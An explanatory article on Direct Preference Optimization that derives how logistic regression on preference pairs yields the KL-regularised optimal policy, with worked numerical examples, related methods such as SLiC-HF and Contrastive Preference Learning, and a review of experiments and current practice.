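# Learning an Optimal Policy by Logistic Regression on Preference Pairs

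## What problem is being solved, and what is it reduced to?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A human or machine annotator picks the better response in each pair, and the training aims to make the model's own responses more like the preferred ones. Developers can treat this as a classification task, in which the model learns to predict the winner of each pair under the loss function of ordinary logistic regression. The best-known method of this kind is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO takes a problem from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to collect reward, and reduces it to classification.

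### Response probabilities and preference data

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these step probabilities:

$$\pi(y|x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

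A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Real responses are much longer, and a hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about $10^{-30}$, so implementations add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. Researchers call the distribution $\pi(y|x)$ a policy, the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that selects actions in situations. Here the prompt $x$ is the situation and the complete response $y$ is the action.

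Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, the response the annotator preferred (the chosen response) and the other response (the rejected response). *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses a popular set of 64,000 human judgments comparing machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. Many newer sets involve no human annotator. A strong model often judges the responses, as Lambert describes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online textbook. The developers of two 2025 models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a related model with 0.6 billion.

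Comparisons are popular because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it far easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score each on a consistent scale, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. But a triple records only which response won, not by how much, and it contains no information about responses the annotator did not see.

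### The objective

Suppose for the moment that a reward function $r(x,y)$ scores every response. The obvious aim would be a policy with the highest possible expected reward. Practitioners add a restraint. They fix a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training began, and charge the new policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

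The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy puts more probability on responses that were unlikely under the old one. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalised. The whole expression is called the KL-regularised objective.

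To see what $\beta$ does, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2.

| Probability of the better response | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
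| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

At $\beta = 1$ the best policy still gives the worse response about 27% of the time, and a policy that always gives the better one scores lower than the policy before training. At $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy puts almost all the probability on the better response. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that produces very different responses can get high scores for bad text. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

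The first term is hard to optimize because its expectation is over responses that the policy itself generates, so the data change whenever the policy changes. Text is also discrete, so one cannot simply differentiate through the sampling step. Developers therefore turned to reinforcement learning.

### Logistic regression on score differences

Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a student passes an exam, given hours of study. The model computes a score, say $z = -4 + 1 \times \text{hours}$, and converts it into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Five hours of study give $z = 1$ and a probability of 0.73. The score is the log-odds of passing, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of passing, so the intercept $-4$ is the log-odds for a student who did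 not study.

Fitting the model means choosing the numbers $-4$ and $1$ so that it gives high probability to what happened. The loss for each student, called binary cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model predicts a 0.73 chance of passing, the loss is 0.31 for a pass and 1.31 for a fail. If it predicts 0.99 and the student fails, the loss is 4.6. When 73% of similar students pass, the average loss is lowest if the model predicts 0.73 for them, so the method estimates probabilities rather than just predicting pass or fail.

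The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, applies the same machinery to contests. It assumes that each item has a score and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. If the first response's score is higher by 1, it wins with probability 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, with probability 0.95. If $u$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the cross-entropy for the pair is $\log(1+e^{-u})$, the logistic loss. In a tournament with a fixed list of players, minimizing this loss is logistic regression with one coefficient per player. Responses to prompts are nearly all new, so a neural network has to compute their scores from the text, but the loss is the same. Real annotators may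 not behave as the formula assumes.

(The 0.73 in the table is the same number. With $\beta = 1$ and an indifferent reference policy, the best policy on two responses picks the better one exactly as often as a Bradley-Terry annotator would prefer it. DPO rests on a general form of this link.)

Unlike the exam example, this regression has no intercept. If the first response beats the second with probability $p$, swapping them must give $1-p$. An intercept $b$ would break this symmetry, since $\sigma(u+b)$ and $\sigma(-u+b)$ sum to one only when $b = 0$. Preference data also list the chosen response first in every triple, so a model with an intercept could push its loss towards zero by making $b$ very large, without learning useful scores.

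Predicted choices depend only on differences between rewards, so the preference data cannot fix the rewards' absolute level. Rewards of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as rewards of 103 and 102, and the added constant can differ for every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by such a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective. The optimal policy stays the same because adding a constant to the reward of every response for a prompt raises all policies' expected reward equally.

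### Two-stage RLHF and its cost

After an initial round of training on good example responses, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) handles the problem in two stages. First, developers turn a copy of the language model into an explicit reward model by adding a layer that outputs a single number and fitting the model to the preference pairs with the logistic loss. Then the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score minus the KL penalty. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

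The first stage is already classification, and few people complained about it. The difficulties were in the second. Zhao and colleagues point out that PPO needs a reward network and a value network, which predicts future reward, and that each may be as large as the policy. All of them are usually held in memory together, which limits the size of the model one can train on given hardware. Each step also has to wait for the policy to generate text. Tuning the procedure takes specialist skill, and Zhao and colleagues compared their method with another team's published PPO outputs because reimplementing PPO correctly was, in their words, "non-trivial". Some of these difficulties have since eased. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe newer algorithms, including GRPO, that don't use a value network. These still generate text during training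 and need something to score it.

### What a reduction is

In learning theory, a reduction converts a hard learning problem into easier ones, solves those with an existing algorithm, and converts the answers back. A textbook case, described in *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015), is sorting examples into $k$ classes using one yes-or-no classifier per class. A reduction is valuable because of its guarantee, which in this case is that if the yes-or-no classifiers have an average error rate of $\epsilon$, the combined classifier has an error rate of at most $(k-1)\epsilon$.

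That guarantee is weaker than it looks when the data are noisy. Suppose an example belongs to class A with probability 0.46 and to B or C with probability 0.27 each. The best answer for each class's yes-or-no classifier is "no", since no class reaches one half. The combined classifier then has to guess among the three and errs two times in three, although always answering A would err only 54% of the time. Beygelzimer and colleagues call a reduction consistent if optimal solutions to the small problems always yield an optimal solution to the large one. This reduction is not consistent, and they fix the example by having the base learners estimate probabilities instead of answering yes or no. Preference data are noisy in the same way because annotators disagree, so a reduction that uses estimated probabilities has a clear advantage over one that only counts wins.

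A second worry is that a reduction may create small problems that the available classifiers cannot represent. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the example of three classes placed at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, where no single threshold separates the middle class from the other two. Consistency results usually compare against the best of all conceivable predictors, but a real network can represent only some of them.

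### From reinforcement learning to classification

Treating a policy as a classifier is an idea two decades older than DPO. In *Reinforcement Learning as Classification*, Lagoudakis and Parr (2003) put a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, inside a reinforcement-learning loop. Their companion paper, *Approximate Policy Iteration Using Large-Margin Classifiers* (2003), explains that simulated runs estimate how well each action works in a sample of situations, and the classifier then extends the improved choices to all situations. The method learned to balance a pendulum and ride a simulated bicycle, but it had no reduction-style guarantee.

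In *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, Langford and Zadrozny (2005) reduced reinforcement learning to classification. For a task of $T$ steps, they defined $T$ classification problems. The classifier at each step must pick the action with the highest expected reward, given the earlier classifiers' choices and assuming optimal actions afterwards. They proved that the policy's regret, its shortfall in expected reward against the optimal policy, equals the sum of the classifiers' regrets. The proof needs no assumption about how the environment behaves. But the correct labels depend on the optimal policy, which is still unknown, and they acknowledged that their result does not show how to build the training sets or how to trace a late reward back to an early action.

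Preference data on whole responses remove part of that difficulty. Each response counts as one action, so there is a single step and no credit to spread over time, and the annotator provides the label. But the number of actions is much larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of a hundred tokens. Langford and Zadrozny's bound for yes-or-no classifiers contains a sum over all available actions, so it would be too loose to guarantee anything in practice. A reduction for language models has to rely on something else, and DPO relies on the assumption that the annotator's choices follow a particular form.

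The classifier in the 2003 and 2005 work takes a situation and outputs an action, so it is itself a policy. A classifier of preference pairs instead takes two responses and outputs the probability that the first is better, and it is not obvious how to get a policy from that. Preference-based reinforcement learning, which took shape around 2012, moved from the first kind of classifier towards the second. Lagoudakis and Parr's procedure learns from a situation only if one action is clearly better than all the others, whereas a learner that ranks actions can use any clear comparison, even between two mediocre actions. But according to Rafailov and colleagues, most methods in this field still followed the two-stage pattern of first estimating a hidden scoring function and then optimising a policy against it.

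Two papers of May 2023 dropped the second stage for language models. In SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues trained the policy directly on pairs, with a loss that falls until the log-probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the other by a fixed margin, plus a term that keeps the model close to its earlier training. Human raters preferred the summaries of a 770-million-parameter model trained this way to those of a 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66% of comparisons. But its summaries were longer, and the two systems were about even at equal length. This version also still relied on an 11-billion-parameter ranking model to label fresh samples. A version trained on the human pairs alone scored nearly as well on an automatic measure, but its outputs kept getting longer during training.

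Lambert calls SLiC-HF the first modern method of its type but notes that it did not catch on. Developers instead used DPO or its variants, for models from Zephyr in October 2023 to Llama 3 and Tülu 3. DPO keeps the logistic loss used to train reward models, but scores each response by its probability under the policy relative to its probability under the reference policy. Zhao and colleagues had offered SLiC-HF as a procedure that took less compute than PPO and worked about as well. Rafailov and colleagues made a stronger claim for DPO, that under the Bradley-Terry assumption the policy that minimises the classification loss is the one that maximises the KL-regularised objective.

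## How does fitting a classifier yield an optimal policy?

DPO works because the KL-regularised objective has a closed-form solution, which gives the optimal policy for any reward function. Rearranging that formula gives a reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Rafailov and colleagues substituted this expression for the reward into the Bradley-Terry model, which turned a loss for fitting rewards into a loss for fitting policies.

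### The optimal policy as a formula

Take a single prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. Expected reward and KL divergence are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one expectation (with the fixed prompt left out of the notation for a moment):

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

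The expectation on the right would be a KL divergence if its denominator were a probability distribution. But the denominator's values, added up over all responses, generally don't come to one. Dividing by their sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective for this prompt now equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The choice of policy affects only the KL term, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and its score is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

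The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. This formula is older than DPO and is of little direct use for language models, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The derivation assumes that $\pi$ can be any distribution.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the model can give only three responses to a user's request for help, with rewards 0, 1 and 2.

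| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Times $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| "Yes, later" | 1 | 0.3 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| "Yes, now" | 2 | 0.2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| Sum | | 1.0 | 2.793 | 1.000 | |

"Yes, later" drops from 0.300 to 0.292, even though a Bradley-Terry annotator prefers it to "No" 73% of the time. A response gains probability only if its factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is larger than $Z(x)$, that is, if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$. Here that threshold is 1.027, and "Yes, later" has a reward of 1. The threshold equals the optimal policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty. A chosen response can therefore be better than the rejected one and still become less likely, even when the optimisation is perfect. In real training runs, chosen responses also become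 less likely for other reasons.

### What beta does

The same three responses with other values of $\beta$:

| β | "No" | "Yes, later" | "Yes, now" | Threshold $\beta\log Z$ | Expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.429 | 0.315 | 0.256 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
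| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.31 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

At $\beta = 5$ the policy stays close to the reference policy, and "No" remains the most likely response despite having the lowest reward. At $\beta = 0.5$ the policy produces "Yes, now" four times in five. "Yes, later" gains probability at $\beta = 5$ but loses it at the two smaller values, because a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds a threshold that depends on $\beta$. For very large $\beta$ this threshold is close to the reference policy's average reward, 0.7. As $\beta$ shrinks, the threshold rises towards the highest reward available, so fewer responses exceed it.

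In DPO, developers choose $\beta$ before training, and it is a fixed multiplier in the loss. In *Lecture 6* of his online course, Lambert contrasts this with reinforcement learning on fresh samples, where some runs adjust the strength of the KL penalty during training. He warns that with a small $\beta$ the policy can over-optimise, fitting the preference data so closely that its text gets worse.

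### From policies back to rewards

Write $\rho^*(x,y)$ for the ratio $\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, the factor by which the optimal policy changes a response's reference probability. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho^*(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratios are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Each is 1.027 below the true reward because the $\log Z$ term is missing, but the gaps between them are exactly 1, the same as the gaps between the true rewards. With $\beta = 0.5$, the log-ratios are −2.613, −0.613 and 1.387. These are 2 apart, so multiplying them by $\beta$ gives gaps of 1 again.

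The Bradley-Terry model needs only the gaps. When two responses answer the same prompt, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho^*(x,y_1) - \beta\log\rho^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sum over all possible responses, $Z$, has canceled. It would not cancel if the two answers were to different prompts, since each prompt has its own $Z$.

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is still unknown, so DPO puts a trainable network $\pi_\theta$ in its place and fits it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

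$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ is the implicit reward of a response. This is the logistic loss from reward modelling, with the implicit reward as the score. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for annotators who rank several responses instead of two, and $Z$ cancels there too. According to Lambert, practitioners use that version far less.

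### Why the fitted policy is the optimal one

Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the substitution is valid even though $\pi_\theta$ is not optimal for the annotator's reward when training starts. When $\hat r_\theta$ is put into the formula for the optimal policy, the reference probabilities cancel and $Z$ becomes the sum of $\pi_\theta$ over all responses, which is one, so the formula returns $\pi_\theta$. Two-stage RLHF finds a reward and then has to search for its optimal policy. In DPO, fitting the reward also fits its optimal policy, so once the classifier's probabilities match the annotator's on all pairs, $\pi_\theta$ is already optimal for the annotator's reward.

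The annotator's true reward usually doesn't have the DPO form, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but it is equivalent to a reward that does. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that every class of equivalent rewards contains a member of the DPO form, provided $\beta$ is positive and the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. They obtain this member by subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class. In the example, the rewards (0, 1, 2), (100, 101, 102) and all their other shifts form one class, and its DPO member at $\beta = 1$ is (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973).

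Each class has only one such member. If the implicit rewards of two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt, then $\pi'(y|x) = \pi(y|x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response $y$. Both sides must sum to one over all responses, so $f(x) = 0$.

So the DPO form can represent any Bradley-Terry preference probabilities, and requiring the policy's probabilities to sum to one fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. Developers of explicit reward models typically set this constant themselves by shifting the rewards to average zero. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that it accounts for some of PPO's instability. The constant doesn't change the optimum, but the estimated gradients can be very noisy unless it is subtracted, and the value network that PPO uses to subtract it can be hard to train. The theorem concerns what can be represented across all conceivable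 policies, and doesn't guarantee what a finite dataset will produce.

### The gradient

Write $u$ for the implicit reward gap of a pair. The slope of the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-u})$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference policy is fixed, so its terms vanish when one differentiates with respect to the weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big]$$

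The last bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor in front of it is a weight equal to the probability that the classifier currently assigns to the wrong outcome. Training usually starts from the reference policy, where all gaps are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. A pair with a gap of 2 has weight 0.12, and a pair with a gap of −2, which the classifier gets wrong, has weight 0.88. Ordinary logistic regression weights its examples in the same way.

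The weight matters a great deal in practice. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without it, raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. Asked to summarise Reddit posts, the model produced texts that consisted almost entirely of the word "when". They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering. A log-probability has no lower bound, so without the weight, training never stops pushing down the rejected response's probability, whereas in DPO the push weakens as the gap grows.

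### One training step

In the intended procedure, developers sample two responses per prompt from the reference policy and have annotators compare them. When using a public dataset whose source model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference policy, so that the responses in the dataset are not too unlikely under it. Each training step then takes a batch of pairs and does the following for every pair.

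1. Add up the token log-probabilities of the chosen response under the policy, and do the same for the rejected response.
2. Compute the same two sums under the reference policy.
3. For each model, subtract the rejected response's sum from the chosen response's. Take the policy's difference minus the reference's and multiply by $\beta$ to get the gap $u$.
4. Compute the loss $\log(1+e^{-u})$ and adjust the policy's weights to reduce it, leaving the reference policy alone.

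Suppose the policy's log-probabilities are −118 for the chosen response and −113 for the rejected one, and the reference policy's are −120 and −110. The chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's is −5 under the policy and −10 under the reference, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the gap is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. The classifier predicts that the chosen response wins with probability 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. The classifier gets this pair right because the policy has moved toward the chosen response relative to the reference policy, where it started, even though it is still about 150 times more likely to write the rejected response ($e^5 \approx 148$).

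At this $\beta$, a predicted win rate of 73% requires a log-ratio gap of 10, which is a 22,000-fold change in the relative odds of the two responses. Small changes at many tokens can add up to a gap this large, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

Training generates no text, and the reference log-probabilities never change, so they can be computed once in advance, which Lambert notes halves peak memory use. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ by default, with $\beta = 0.5$ for summarisation. Lambert recalls that other teams needed some months after the paper's release to find data and settings that worked, and that the learning rates turned out to be surprisingly low.

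### A second derivation, for sequences of actions

A robot takes many actions in changing situations, and annotators compare short segments of its behaviour. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives a logistic loss for this setting from a different assumption about annotators.

The usual preference model adds up the rewards within each segment and applies Bradley-Terry to the totals. Suppose the only reward comes from reaching a goal. Two segments that both stop short of it have equal totals, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, even if the robot moves towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. Hejna and colleagues assume instead that people judge by regret, meaning how far the actions fell short of optimal ones. They cite earlier work in which regret described human choices better than summed reward did.

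In reinforcement learning, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $V^*(s)$ is the value of acting optimally from $s$ onwards. Their difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the advantage of the action, and the sum of advantages over a segment is its regret with the sign reversed. Hejna and colleagues then add a bonus for randomness to the objective, with a coefficient $\alpha$. With a finite set of actions, this amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. The optimal policy under this objective satisfies

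$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$$

Log-probabilities can therefore replace advantages in the preference model, and the loss of Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+|s_t^+) - \alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-|s_t^-)\right)\right]$$

where plus marks the preferred segment, minus the other one, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later steps count for less. No partition function has to cancel here, because $V^*$ already contains it. Two segments can thus start in different states, whereas DPO needs both responses to share a prompt. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited preferences of the regret type, and a network able to represent the answer, minimising this loss recovers the optimal policy.

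If each segment is a single action and both segments start in the same state, $V^*$ cancels and the regret model is the same as Bradley-Terry on rewards. Replacing the randomness bonus with a KL penalty then gives exactly DPO. So when the actions are whole responses to the same prompt, it makes no difference whether annotators judge by reward or by regret.

CPL is also literally a logistic regression. The coefficients are the log-probabilities of every action in every state, and each comparison is a row of data, with $\gamma^t$ for actions in the preferred segment, $-\gamma^t$ for those in the other and 0 elsewhere. There are normally far fewer comparisons than coefficients, so many policies fit equally well. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which annotators compare only the first two and prefer each equally often. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8)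 have the same loss, although the second mostly takes an action nobody has judged. In practice, they multiply the rejected segment's sum of discounted log-probabilities by a factor below one, which breaks such ties in favour of actions that occur in the data.

The researchers tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. The main method they compared it with fits a reward and then runs offline reinforcement learning on it. With 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, CPL did better on five of the six tasks when the policy received the positions of the arm and objects directly, and about equally well on most tasks when it worked from images. When training from images, CPL took 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, while the other method took 16.5 hours and used 9.6 million. But the researchers computed synthetic preference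 labels from the regret of a near-perfect policy, so the data matched CPL's central assumption.

CPL had mixed results with real annotators, who supplied only 100 or 500 preferences per dataset. It scored 109 against the rival's 89 on a simulated hopping task, but 48 against 72 on a walking task. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking data don't follow the regret model because a single person labelled them using rules fixed in advance. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL and its KL version.

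### Reading DPO token by token

The original derivation treats a whole response as one action, while PPO works on individual tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, removed this mismatch by deriving DPO again with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Under the KL-regularised objective the optimal policy then satisfies, at every token,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

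If we add this up over a response, each intermediate $V^*$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave the total reward minus the value of the prompt, $V^*(s_0)$. Two responses to the same prompt share that value, so it cancels when we compare them, just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did, which gives the same DPO loss.

To illustrate this with the three-response example, suppose "Yes, later" and "Yes, now" are each split into two tokens. The reference policy starts with "No" or "Yes" at 0.5 each, and after "Yes" it continues with "later" at 0.6 or "now" at 0.4. Under the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$, "Yes" has probability 0.821, followed by "later" at 0.356 or "now" at 0.644. The log-ratios are 0.496 for "Yes", −0.523 for "later" and 0.477 for "now". "Yes" has a positive log-ratio, even though the reward comes only at the end, because it can lead to the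 best response. "Later" has a negative one because "now" is the better continuation. The log-ratios for "Yes" and "later" add up to −0.027, the same value "Yes, later" had before the split.

Credit assignment means working out which steps deserve praise or blame for a result. Rafailov and colleagues looked for it in a trained model by running DPO on Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using the Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management, and computed the implicit reward of each token. The false details stood out in the scores, while the scores of the other tokens changed little. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from chosen examples, and Rafailov and colleagues call it qualitative. The labels constrain only the totals of the two responses, so how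 a fitted model splits a total among tokens depends on the training data.

A second prediction was easier to measure. If the log-ratios contain the future value of each token, then searching for the most probable response under a DPO policy means searching for high reward plus the reference policy's log-probability. Beam search does this by keeping several of the most likely partial responses at each step. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, keeping five candidates raised the win rate over the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. The paper interprets this as a sign of over-optimisation, which is expected when searching hard for a reward that the model has learned imperfectly.

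### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large continued the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure how well each method optimised the objective. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs. Across 22 training runs with different settings and methods, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. This is the paper's clearest evidence that DPO optimises its intended objective. The labels were also unusually consistent, because the more positive continuation always won, whereas the Bradley-Terry model describes noisy choices.

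For summarisation, they trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against ones written by people. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57% when both always picked the most likely next token. With more random sampling, PPO's win rate fell sharply, while DPO's held up better. In a direct comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its prompt included concision as a criterion and 47% when it did not. The team also tested both models on news articles without retraining them, and DPO won 36% of the time against the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

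The dialogue test used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, each ending in two replies and a human choice between them. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the dataset's chosen replies in GPT-4's judgment. It did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which is far too slow for ordinary use. The comparison with PPO is weak because the one public PPO model tested did no better than the base Pythia model, so the best-of-128 method served as a rough stand-in.

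The experiments gave good evidence that DPO could match PPO on small models with much less compute. They did not show how well it would do on larger ones.

### Present use

Larger models followed within about a year. Lambert lists Nemotron-4, with 340 billion parameters, among the models trained with DPO or a variant. His examples from 2025 are Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, which both come with preference data for direct alignment algorithms, his name for DPO and its relatives.

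Developers still use this stage for general preference tuning, now mostly on synthetic preferences, but they have changed which responses they use. Tülu 3, from November 2024, included responses from the model being trained, so that the loss would act on text the model was likely to write. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams paired responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one, on the theory that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than their source.

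Researchers shifted their attention to reinforcement learning in 2025 and to tool use in 2026. In Lambert's account, DPO is now one of several interchangeable optimisers in a process with many rounds of feedback. He still recommends that most practitioners start with direct alignment on synthetic preferences, because it is simple to implement and performs well for its cost. He also thinks the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

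## What does the loss estimate?

DPO returns the optimal policy only if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, because DPO has to build every prediction from one score per response, and some preferences don't fit that form. The logistic loss itself doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model. A predictor that minimises the loss without restrictions recovers the annotators' preference probabilities, whatever they are.

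### The best possible predictor

Suppose a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first of two responses with probability $p$. A predictor gives the pair a number $u$, which is positive if it favours the first response. Its expected loss is

$$p\,\log(1+e^{-u}) + (1-p)\,\log(1+e^{u})$$

The slope of this expression in $u$ is $\sigma(u) - p$. The loss therefore falls as long as the predicted probability $\sigma(u)$ is below $p$ and rises once it is above, so the minimum is where the two are equal:

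$$u^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the first response to the second, and let $u$ be the predicted log-odds of that preference. The expected loss is lowest when $u$ equals the true log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For $p = 0.7$, this is $u = 0.847$, where the loss is 0.611. A more confident prediction of $u = 2$ has a loss of 0.727, which is worse than the 0.693 from predicting no preference ($u = 0$). If annotators always prefer the first response ($p = 1$), the loss keeps falling as $u$ grows, so no finite $u$ minimizes it.

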